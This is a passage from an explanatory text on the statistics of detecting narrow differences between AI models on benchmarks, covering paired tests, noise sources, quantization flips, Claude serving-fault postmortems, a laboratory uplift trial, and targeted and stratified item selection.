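The same two steps that gave the minimum detectable effect now give the number of items:

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{(\pi\delta)^2}$$

For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the squared bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

The largest possible difference is δ = 1, where the old system always fails the difference items and the new one always passes them. If these items make up 1% of the benchmark and the systems never disagree on anything else, every discordant item will favour the new system. Six discordant items are then enough for significance, because a fair coin lands the same way six times in a row only 3.1% of the time (for five times it is 6.25%, which is too often). By exact calculation, a benchmark needs 790 items to have an 80% chance of containing at least six difference items.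 The formula, which uses a normal approximation, gives 777.

If the systems also disagree by chance on 10% of the other items, the benchmark needs about 8,500 items to reach 80% power. A benchmark of that size contains about 85 items with a real difference and about 850 chance disagreements, which typically move the net score by 29 in either direction. With the original 790 items, power would fall from 80% to about 13%.

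| Difference share π | Items needed, no random disagreement | Random disagreement on 2% of the other items | Random disagreement on 10% of the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 | 85 | 141 |
| 0.05 | 157 | 209 | 447 |
| 0.02 | 394 | 769 | about 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 790 | about 2,300 | about 8,500 |

(The column without random disagreement uses the exact test, and the others use the formula. All of them assume δ = 1.)

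Without random disagreement, halving π doubles the number of items, since the evaluator has to search through twice as many to find the same few. With 10% random disagreement, halving π from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies the number by 3.7. Dividing out the formula shows why:

$$N \approx 7.85\left(\frac{d}{\pi\delta^2} + \frac{(1-\pi)\,\eta}{\pi^2\delta^2} - 1\right)$$

The d term comes from the difference items and grows as 1/π. The η term comes from luck on all the other items and grows as 1/π², as in forced-choice tests. The two terms are equal when the difference items and luck produce the same number of disagreements, which happens at a π of about 9% for δ = 1 and η = 0.10. Below that share, the η term is the larger of the two.

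The developer's case already falls on the wrong side of this threshold. With π = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the test needs about 2,400 questions for 80% power. About 560 would be enough if the two versions never disagreed by chance on the questions where there is no real difference.

Wang offers a way to estimate η and so judge whether 0.10 is realistic. Suppose that on each question, two models have the same success rate, so there are no difference items. Suppose also that these rates vary across questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the models' overall accuracy. This distribution puts most questions close to certain success or certain failure and spreads the rest in between. If u is the success rate on a question, the models disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u), which averages to p(1 − p) over the distribution. The two models would therefore disagree on 25% of the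 questions at 50% accuracy and on 9% at 90% accuracy.

Wang found that this rule fitted most pairs of models on many benchmarks. It predicts 24% disagreement between Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen, which matches the observed rate. But it predicts 21% for the two calme models, which disagreed on only 0.4% of the questions. An η of 0.10 is therefore plausible for two unrelated models with accuracies near 90%, but probably far too high for a model and a lightly edited version of it.

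### Reducing the noise

The easiest improvement is to analyse the answers in pairs. An unpaired analysis compares the two total scores as if the models had answered different questions, which ignores their tendency to get the same questions wrong. For the 40 comparisons that Kotawala studied on a public leaderboard, an unpaired test would typically have needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. This is close to the factor of 2 implied by Wang's rule, since the variance of the difference would be 2p(1 − p) for separate sets of questions instead of p(1 − p).

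The evaluator can also ask each question several times and average the scores. To see how much this helps, we have to split the noise in two. *Prediction noise* arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. *Data noise* arises because the benchmark contains one sample of questions and not another, and the difference between the models varies from question to question. Averaging over K answers divides the variance from prediction noise by K but leaves the data noise alone. In Miller's version of the sample-size formula, the variance of the paired difference becomes

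$$\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

where ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' long-run averages, and each σ² is the average variance of one model's repeated answers to the same question.

Asking each question several times works well when differences are rare. On an item with no real difference, the long-run averages are equal by definition, so all the disagreement is prediction noise, which enough repetition removes. In the developer's benchmark, prediction noise makes up about 94% of the variance. The test has a power of 44% with one answer per question, about 84% with three, and about 95% with five.

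Adding new questions is still more efficient than repeating old ones if new questions are easy to get. The developer could reach 80% power with about 2,400 questions answered once, whereas asking the original 1,000 three times takes 3,000 answers from each version. Repetition reduces only one of the two kinds of noise that new questions reduce. It makes sense when good questions are scarce, as they often are when an expert has to write each one.

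According to Wang, two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowers this gap to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Averaging each problem's score over five successive snapshots of each run raised z from 1.7 to 3.5.

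Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new setting. Suppose one model answers a true-or-false question correctly 49% of the time and another 51% of the time. At temperature zero, each always gives its more likely answer, so the first model always fails and the second always passes. A trivial difference now looks as large as possible, and repeating the question won't average it away. In Miller's example, in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions. When Wang compared two temperatures on a programming benchmark, most of the noise was data noise at the lower temperature and prediction noise at the higher one, but the total was about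 the same.

But averaging can also make very small differences significant. Wang imagines two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on each of 100 true-or-false questions. With enough repetitions, the difference will be significant. But if users ask each model many times and take the majority answer, both models will be right on every question.

### Related questions and two leaderboards

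The formulas so far assume that questions are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones. MGSM has the same mathematics problems in many languages, and DROP asks many questions about each passage. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than ten about different passages. Miller found that accounting for these groups made the standard error of Anthropic models' scores 1.9 times as large on MGSM and 3 times as large on DROP. Offsetting a threefold increase would take about nine times as many passages.

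Grouping matters especially for rare differences because they tend to cluster. Suppose the developer's 50 date questions all referred to one railway timetable. The evaluator could be sure that the new version reads *that* timetable better, but would have only one observation on whether it reads timetables better in general.

Kotawala's reanalysis of two public leaderboards shows how much this can change a conclusion. Kotawala calls a pair of models *unresolved* if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant, as the HellaSwag gap was under one version of the test.

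The data from the older leaderboard, Open LLM Leaderboard v1, covered five small open models on four tasks, which gives 40 pairwise comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less, four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points, and none with a larger gap. On the other leaderboard, Kotawala compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro with the next one down, and four of the nine pairs were unresolved.

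These counts treat the questions as independent. Kotawala then grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject and multiplied the required number of questions by the *design effect*,

$$1 + (\bar m - 1)\,\rho$$

where $\bar m$ is the average number of questions per subject, here 859, and ρ is the correlation between the paired differences within a subject. Because the groups are so large, even a tiny correlation has a big effect. The median correlation was only 0.001, yet it nearly doubled the required number. After this correction, 6 of the 9 pairs were unresolved.

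In one of the two pairs that changed, the fourth-ranked model, calme-2.4-rys-78b, beats the fifth, Reflection-70B, by 6.6 points. A gap that large would ordinarily take about 430 questions to detect, but the correction raises this to 13,621. Kotawala attributes the increase to the gap coming mostly from particular subjects, which makes the differences within a subject resemble each other.

The correction is right if the 14 subjects are a sample and the evaluator wants to know how the models would compare on other subjects. But the evidence for a difference on these 14 subjects is strong, since calme alone was right 1,871 times and Reflection alone 1,076 times, a gap that luck could hardly produce. The correction leaves the pair unresolved because the difference is large in some subjects and small or absent in others.

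The count of six also depends on how the questions are grouped. When Kotawala repeatedly redrew the 14 subjects at random, six pairs were unresolved in 55% of the draws and five in nearly all the others. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping the questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. Random groups, used as a control, left the original four unresolved.

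### Gains and losses that cancel

The formula for N also assumes that the difference items mostly favour the same system. If gains and losses are equal, as in the earlier example of 25 questions each way, there is no net difference for McNemar's test to detect.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in compressed language models. Developers often compress a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then check that its benchmark scores have hardly changed. Dutta and colleagues tested six compression methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers *flipped* from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

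Damage to a model can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance is more likely to change them. This helps offset the fact that, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered questions from the exam benchmark MMLU correctly, the probability it gave its chosen option exceeded that of the runner-up by 0.76 on average. When it was wrong, the margin was 0.43. After one form of 4-bit compression, 5.0% of this model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

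Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At these rates, compression makes 30 of its right answers wrong and changes 53 of its wrong answers. If 40% of those 53 become correct, which is slightly better than chance, the model gains 21 right answers. Its accuracy falls by 0.9 points, and McNemar's test gives a z of about 1.3, which is not significant, even though 51 answers switched between right and wrong.

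The testing procedure can't have produced most of the flips. The multiple-choice benchmarks in this study score a model by the probabilities it gives to the options, so running the same model again should give almost the same result. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits, one of the gentler compression methods, also caused hardly any flips. Still, some flips may reflect only a small shift between two options that the model found almost equally likely. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter in practice because compressed models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4. That test had only 80 conversations, but its result fits their other finding that the number of flips closely tracks how far the model's probabilities have moved overall.

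A count of disagreements is harder to interpret when models choose their words at random, because two runs of the same model will also disagree. For example, Arcee-Blitz alone was right on 1,449 questions and Homer-Qwen alone on 1,439, a gap of 0.08 points. Chance could easily produce these counts if the models were equally good on every question.

However, Kotawala's correlation within subjects is 0.012 for this pair, clearly above the zero we would expect if all the disagreements were luck. Since the overall gap is almost zero, Arcee-Blitz must be better in some subjects and Homer-Qwen in others. The correlation implies a gap of about 5 points in a typical subject, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3 to 7. Someone choosing between the two models for work in a single subject would do better to compare them on that subject's questions.

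## Cases where a broad evaluation met a narrow difference

The example of the developer's date questions was invented, but real faults can be just as narrow. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the servers that run the company's Claude models. The company investigated because users kept complaining, and it admits that its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting."

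### A fault on 0.8% of requests

On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. The misrouted requests got worse answers. At first, they made up about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in the distribution of traffic on 29 August raised that share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Anthropic doesn't report how many questions its evaluations contain or how much quality drops on a misrouted request, so the table below is only an illustration. It assumes that the model normally passes 80% of the questions and that the evaluator compares a run from before the fault with one from after it, without pairing results by question.

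| Share of requests misrouted | Questions per run if the fault spoils every misrouted answer | Questions per run if it spoils one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's Bedrock service) | 1.2 million | 121 million |
| 0.8% (at first) | 62,000 | 6.1 million |
| 16% (worst hour) | 180 | 16,000 |

If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, even a fault that spoils every misrouted answer lowers the score only from 80% to 79.4%. The last column may be closer to the truth, because one of Anthropic's explanations is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If the model recovers nine times in ten, the evaluator needs about a hundred times as many questions. Pairing the answers by question would reduce the number of questions needed from 62,000 to about 20,000, if chance alone changes the result on a tenth of the questions.

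The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and the table makes that plausible for the first weeks. In the worst hour, though, a fairly small evaluation could have detected a fault that spoiled every misrouted answer, if someone had run it then and its requests had gone through the same routing as users' requests.

If test requests never take the faulty route, the difference share in the test is zero, and even a million questions will flag a difference only by chance. Anthropic doesn't say outright that this happened, but its remedies include running quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems" to catch faults like the routing error. Another of the three faults, a compiler bug that could remove the most likely next word from consideration, appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations.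 Turning on debugging tools could also make it appear or disappear. A test that batched its requests differently might never have triggered the bug.

Some users were better placed to notice. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so one person's share of bad answers could be far above 0.8%. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message. Others saw nothing wrong, and the company received contradictory reports. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read to investigate.

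The remaining fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added a direct test for unexpected characters. If the fault affects one answer in 1,000 and a healthy model never makes this mistake, 1,600 answers give an 80% chance of detecting the fault, because a single occurrence is enough. An unpaired comparison of accuracy would need about 3.9 million questions per run, even if every affected answer counted as wrong. However, engineers can write the direct test only when they know what the fault looks like.

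### One evaluation out of a broader set

Anthropic's April 2026 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

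The earliest change reduced how much the model reasons by default. Internal tests showed what appeared to be slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers, but it reversed the decision when users objected. Anthropic publishes no breakdown that would show whether the loss fell mainly on a few hard tasks.

The next change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn in the session, so the model no longer had its earlier reasons for what it was doing. Code reviews, several kinds of automated test and employees' daily use did not catch the bug. It cannot appear on any item in a benchmark that starts a new session for each question and never leaves it idle.

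The last change was an instruction to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task required more, and to write even less between steps. The company tested the instruction for several weeks, found no loss on the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. After the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

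The broader set of evaluations seems to have helped here, probably because it happened to include one that was sensitive to this instruction. Anthropic reports a drop on only one evaluation. If the set had ten evaluations of equal size, a 3-point drop on one and no change on the others would have lowered the average by 0.3 points, which is harder to detect. Adding evaluations makes it more likely that one of them covers the affected tasks, but evaluators then have to check each one's results separately.

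Looking at evaluations one at a time raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 evaluations and no real change on any, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level. In this case, luck is a less likely explanation because the same drop appeared in two models. Still, the company does not state how many evaluations it ran or the margin of error on the 3%.

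### Compressed models on short and long texts

Quantization, the kind of compression described in the previous section, stores a model's weights (its internal numbers) in 8 or 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, report more than 500,000 evaluations, mainly of Llama 3.1 models in three sizes. They concluded that FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, was effectively lossless, that a tuned 8-bit integer format lowered scores by 1 to 3% per task, and that a 4-bit format did about as well as the 8-bit integer one. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, every format they tried kept at least about 98% of the original score.

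Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, used only 9,700 test examples and found much larger losses. On average, the 8-bit formats again lost less than a point, but three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The 6.9-point loss was for NF4, the default 4-bit format in some widely used software, and its results varied widely. On OneRuler, which includes finding a fact hidden in a long text in any of 26 languages, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size, gained 0.6.

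A 59-point loss is easy to detect on the right questions. Asking both versions twelve such questions would give a paired test slightly over 80% power if nothing else made the versions disagree. Kurtić and colleagues could not have found this loss in their half-million evaluations because they did not test NF4. They also list multilingual tasks as largely unexplored among their study's limitations. The starkest contrast between the two studies therefore comes from what each one tested, not from averaging.

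Averaging may have hidden a loss concentrated in longer texts. Both studies used the same 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1, made with a method called GPTQ. Kurtić and colleagues reported a single RULER score covering texts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mekala and colleagues argue that this average is too coarse to show that the loss is negligible. In their own tests, losses from 4-bit methods tended to grow with the length of the text. In the results from Kurtić and colleagues, the smallest Llama model's score fell from 82.8 to 81.1. If that score gives equal weight to six lengths, the drop could equally come from a loss of about 10 points at the longest length alone or a loss of 1.7 points at every length.

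A test can also fail to show damage because the original model was already doing badly. On NoCha, where a model must judge a true and a false claim about the same book, the uncompressed models got about 30% of the pairs right, when guessing would get 25%. Mekala and colleagues think this is probably why the losses on NoCha were smaller. Kurtić and colleagues had the same problem on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After they subtracted the score expected from guessing, their smallest model had only 3.7 points left, and its FP8 copy scored 156% of that. They warn that such figures are unreliable.

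Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, point out that a report of a small loss can mean either that the loss is small or that the test could not have detected one. They apply the formula for the minimum detectable effect to NF4 compression. If the original and compressed models disagree on 10% of the questions, a paired comparison can reliably detect a loss of 8.9 points or more with 100 questions and 4.0 points or more with 500. In their pilot, four models each answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the largest of the 16 changes was a loss of 3.2 points. That is below the 4.0-point threshold but above the 2.8-point threshold that would apply if the disagreement rate were 5%. They could not tell which threshold applied because they had not kept the answers to individual questions.

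*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared altered versions of four models with the originals, question by question, on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The main test was a one-sided McNemar's test, which detects only losses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored its working memory of the text in 8 bits lost 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002). Even a 0.29-point loss in a larger Llama model was significant (p = 0.025).

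Many of the compressed models came from the group that ran the 500,000 evaluations, and the paired tests mostly support that group's averages. None of the group's FP8 copies was significantly worse than its original. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.7 points, and an 8-bit integer copy of the larger Llama lost 0.6. These losses are small, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce them.

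A 4-bit copy of the larger Llama lost 39 points. Kübler and colleagues attribute this to an apparent bug in the serving software, since a spot check with different software showed a much smaller loss. As with the misrouted Claude requests, the result depended on the path the requests took.

They also measured how much results change when an unchanged model is run again. Even when the model didn't choose words at random, 1.3% of its results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. The cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Some of the disagreement in a comparison is therefore due to chance, even when the comparison looks deterministic.

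Even with 25,282 questions, a pooled test can miss a narrow loss. At the disagreement rate of about 9% seen in the version that lost 0.79 points, a loss confined to a single 500-question benchmark would have to reach about 24 points for the pooled test to have 80% power. To cover such cases, Kübler and colleagues added a test based on the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss. For a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled test gave p = 0.21 and the added test gave p = 0.014. The lower value might reflect a real loss on one benchmark, or it might be luck, because they ran three tests on each of 17 versions. None of the six benchmarks uses book-length texts, so neither test could have detected losses like those on OneRuler.

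### A laboratory trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work, because some researchers fear that such help could make biological weapons easier to produce. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use only the internet and one that could also use language models. Participants worked alone on a series of tasks for eight weeks. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

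Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The planners had expected 40.4% and 18.8%, rates at which about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Given five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the success rate, to show a significant benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that at the actual 6.6% baseline, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and about 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

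An endpoint that few people reach is like a benchmark full of questions that both models fail, because most participants would probably have missed it with or without a language model.

Combining three tasks into one endpoint also makes it harder to detect help with any one of them. Of the participants with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). If this gap is real, the models help with nothing else, and the people they help do as well as anyone on the later tasks, completion of the full sequence would rise only from 6.6% to 8.2%. Detecting the benefit with 80% power would then take about 160 people per group if the researchers measured cell growing, and more than 3,000 if they measured the full sequence.

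Even so, low power does not show that the trial missed an effect, because a non-significant result was likely if language models gave moderate help and even more likely if they gave none. The group with language models did slightly worse on the main measure. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with both considerable harm and considerable benefit.

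Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial in one statistical model, which uses more of the data than the main measure does. The model estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. But the researchers turned to this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and because of them, and the interval includes a reduction in success of about a quarter.

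They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because the steps of a task follow one another and involve the same people, so an early lead tends to persist. A separate analysis of how far people progressed put the probability that language models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Counting steps is more sensitive than the main endpoint because it includes the progress of people who never finish. However, it doesn't measure the same thing, since a novice who gets further with a language model may still be unable to complete the work.

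## Choosing items where a difference is likely to show

Mekala and colleagues needed only a fairly small set of tests to find large losses from compression, because they chose tests likely to reveal them. In *targeted selection*, the evaluator keeps only the items where a difference is likely to show.

*Stratified sampling* also starts by sorting the pool of items into groups, or strata, before anyone sees the results. But the evaluator then takes some items from every stratum and weights each stratum's result by its share of the pool. This suits an evaluator who wants to know the average difference between two systems, while targeted selection suits one who wants to know whether they differ at all.

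Suppose the developer from the first section searches the 1,000 questions for dates. The search finds all 50 questions that need arithmetic with dates, plus 95 that only mention a date. On these 145 questions, the paired test detects the improvement about 90% of the time, compared with 44% on the full set. Power is higher because the search excludes the other 855 questions, which add about 86 chance disagreements and no improvement.

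### What a screen does to the difference share

Any rule for keeping some items and dropping others is a screen. Let s be the fraction of difference items that the screen keeps, and f the fraction of no-difference items that it also lets through. The kept difference items make up sπ of the original pool and the kept no-difference items make up f(1 − π), so the difference share among the kept items is

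$$\pi' = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Doctors use the same formula to work out how likely it is that a patient with a positive test result has the disease.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs of real and synthetic recordings contain a clue that listeners can use to tell them apart. An engineer checks each pair for background noise and keeps 80 of the 100 pairs with a clue and 90 of the 900 without one. The share of pairs with a clue rises from 10% to 47% (80 of 170). If listeners are right on 80% of the pairs with a clue and guess on the rest, their expected score rises from 53% to 64%, and the number of trials needed for 80% power falls from about 1,700 to about 75. To end up with 75 pairs, the engineer has to check about 440.

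The table shows how other screens would do with the same listeners and the same starting share of 10%.

| Difference items kept (s) | No-difference items kept (f) | Share after screening | Trials needed | Items to screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no screen | no screen | 10% | 1,716 | none |
| 80% | 50% | 15% | about 750 | about 1,420 |
| 80% | 10% | 47% | about 75 | about 440 |
| 80% | 1% | 90% | about 19 | about 210 |
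| 20% | 10% | 18% | about 520 | about 4,700 |

A screen can miss many difference items and still be useful if it rejects nearly all the others. Rejecting the others matters more as differences get rarer. If only 1% of the pairs contain a clue, the engineer's screen raises the share to just 7.5%, because 99 of every 107 pairs that pass it contain none. The screen still cuts the number of trials from about 172,000 to about 3,100.

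The screen in the last row of the table reduces the number of trials but increases the total work. If a screen keeps a fraction k of the whole pool, it multiplies the difference share by s/k and so, by the square law, divides the number of trials by about s²/k². But the evaluator has to screen 1/k items for each one kept, so the number of items to look at is lower than the number of trials needed without a screen only by a factor of s²/k. When s² is smaller than k, the evaluator has to look at more items with a screen than without one. That may still be worthwhile if a program does the screening and people do the judging.

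All of this assumes that listeners do equally well on the clues the screen finds and the clues it misses. A screen probably finds the obvious clues first. If so, $p_1$ is higher on the kept items and the test needs even fewer trials.

The hard part is finding a good screen. Nousaine's advice to play only revealing recordings works only if somebody already knows which ones they are. Evaluators can choose items using what they know about the change, users' complaints or the results of earlier models. They cannot keep the items on which the two systems happened to differ and then test those same answers, because that produces false alarms.

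### Drug trials that admit only likely responders

Medical researchers have studied this design in detail because many newer cancer drugs act on one molecular target and help only patients whose tumours have it. Jiang, Freidlin and Simon (2007) warn in *Biomarker-Adaptive Threshold Design* that trials open to all patients can miss such drugs, since the patients who don't benefit dilute the overall effect. An *enrichment design* therefore admits only patients whose laboratory test results suggest that the drug will work. *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* describes how the developers of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab did this by admitting patients with metastatic cancer whose tumours expressed the protein Her2.

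Richard Simon and Aboubakar Maitournam worked out in 2004 how much such a trial saves. Let γ be the proportion of patients who test positive, and r the drug's effect in negative patients divided by its effect in positive ones. For trials with a yes-or-no outcome, Simon, in *Use of Predictive Biomarker Classifiers in the Design of Pivotal Clinical Trials*, gives the approximate ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{broad}}}{n_{\text{enriched}}} \approx \frac{1}{\left(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,r\right)^2}$$

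where each n is the number of patients that the trial must randomise to reach the same power. If negative patients get no benefit, r is zero and the ratio is 1/γ², which is the law for forced-choice tests with patients in place of trials. The number of patients to screen is larger than the number to randomise by a factor of 1/γ.

| Patients who test positive | Broad trial's size ÷ patients randomised, no benefit in negatives | Broad trial's size ÷ patients screened, no benefit in negatives | Broad trial's size ÷ patients randomised, half the benefit in negatives | Broad trial's size ÷ patients screened, half the benefit in negatives |
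|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.33 |

The last column shows that enrichment can be inefficient. If a tenth of patients test positive and the rest benefit half as much, an enrichment trial has to screen three times as many people as a broad trial would need to enroll.

Simon also works through an example in which 100 patients a year become available for a little over four years, and a quarter of them test positive. The drug halves the death rate of positive patients and does nothing for the others. A broad trial that randomises all 427 patients has a power of 0.45, while an enrichment trial that randomises only the 107 positive patients has a power of 0.90. But if the drug also lowers the death rate of negative patients by 20%, the broad trial's power rises to 0.925, and there is no longer any reason to exclude them.

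The laboratory test can be wrong too. Suppose that a quarter of patients can benefit, and that the test flags 80% of them but also 20% of everyone else. By the screening formula, only 57% of the patients admitted to the trial can benefit, so it must randomise about three times as many people as it would with a perfect test. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* warns that enrichment can severely reduce power when researchers have not settled what counts as a positive result.

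Drug developers have nevertheless used the approach for many drugs, according to *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology*, generally when they had a good understanding of the target's role in the disease. Evaluators of AI systems seldom understand as much about where a change will show. A company that compresses a model or rewords its instructions has no equivalent of the Her2 test for identifying the items likely to be affected.

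### Sampling every stratum

An evaluator who wants the average difference over the whole pool must not drop any part of it, but can still sample some parts more heavily than others. Suppose that stratum h makes up a share $W_h$ of the pool and that the evaluator runs $m_h$ randomly chosen items from it. The estimate of the overall average is the weighted sum of the stratum averages, and its variance is

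$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{m_h}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the results within the stratum. The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator divides the items, as long as every stratum gets at least one. The division affects only the noise.

Adding an item to stratum h reduces the variance by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/m_h^2$. The best division makes this reduction equal in all strata, since otherwise moving an item from one stratum to another would reduce the variance further. So $m_h$ should be proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$, a rule called *Neyman allocation*. Large strata get more items because they carry more weight, and noisy strata get more because their averages are harder to estimate precisely. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) describes the principle as sampling most where the model's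 performance is most uncertain.

The evaluator has to guess $\sigma_h$ before running the test. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a smaller language model to make this guess. The small model answers every question in the pool ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata according to how much the answers vary. The larger model then answers more questions from the strata where the small model's answers vary more.

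With 70 questions to mark, this reduced the squared error of the estimated score by up to 28% compared with random sampling. On average, it saved 22.9% of the marking. The gain is modest partly because Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to their estimate of each stratum's standard deviation, which can be at most 0.5, so no stratum is sampled more than 1.67 times as densely as another.

Such caution seems justified, because Liu and colleagues also tried a more aggressive method that gave each question its own sampling probability, and it did no better than random sampling. If a question is easy for the small model but not for the large one, it is unlikely to be sampled but counts heavily when it is, so a few such questions can dominate the estimate.

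Liu and colleagues estimated a single model's score. For a comparison of two systems, $\sigma_h$ has to be the standard deviation of the paired difference, which is large where the systems often disagree. In 2012, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer derived the sampling probabilities that maximize the power of a test comparing two models' overall error rates for a fixed number of labels. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) finds that choosing which items to label can greatly increase power if a reasonably good model for predicting the labels already exists.

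### Measuring the average or finding a difference

Neyman allocation helps the developer only slightly. The paired difference has a standard deviation of about 0.65 on date questions and 0.32 on the others. If the developer can draw 1,000 questions from a much larger pool with the same mix, Neyman allocation makes 97 of them date questions instead of the usual 50 or so. The standard error of the average difference falls from 1.11 points to 1.05, and the power to detect the 2-point average difference rises from 44% to 48%. The gain is small because date questions are only a twentieth of the pool, so most of the noise in the average still comes from the other questions.

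The best division for detecting *any* difference follows from a different sum. If stratum h has a true average difference of $\delta_h$, a test on $m_h$ of its items gives an expected z of about $\delta_h\sqrt{m_h}/\sigma_h$. When an evaluator combines the strata in the most efficient way, the squares of these values add up:

$$z^2 \approx \sum_h m_h\,\frac{\delta_h^2}{\sigma_h^2}$$

Each item contributes $\delta_h^2/\sigma_h^2$ to the total, so the evaluator should take every item from the stratum where this ratio is highest. The formula does not include the stratum's share of the pool. For the developer, this means running only date questions, and 50 of them are enough for 98% power.

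The two rules lead to opposite choices about noisy items. Suppose the pool also contains a large set of true-or-false questions on which both versions guess, so that they disagree on about half by chance. Neyman allocation takes many of these questions because their noise adds a lot of uncertainty to the overall average. Someone looking for a difference would take none of them, since the versions don't really differ on these questions.

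However, the second rule requires the evaluator to know $\delta_h$, which is what the test is meant to measure. If the developer runs only date questions and the new version has improved at converting units instead, the test will show a difference no more often than its false alarm rate. By contrast, a poor guess at $\sigma_h$ in Neyman allocation only makes the estimate a little noisier.

### Difficulty, discrimination and adaptive tests

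When nobody knows which subject to target, the past results of other models can still show which items tend to separate strong models from weak ones. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, describes each item by a few numbers. In its two-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

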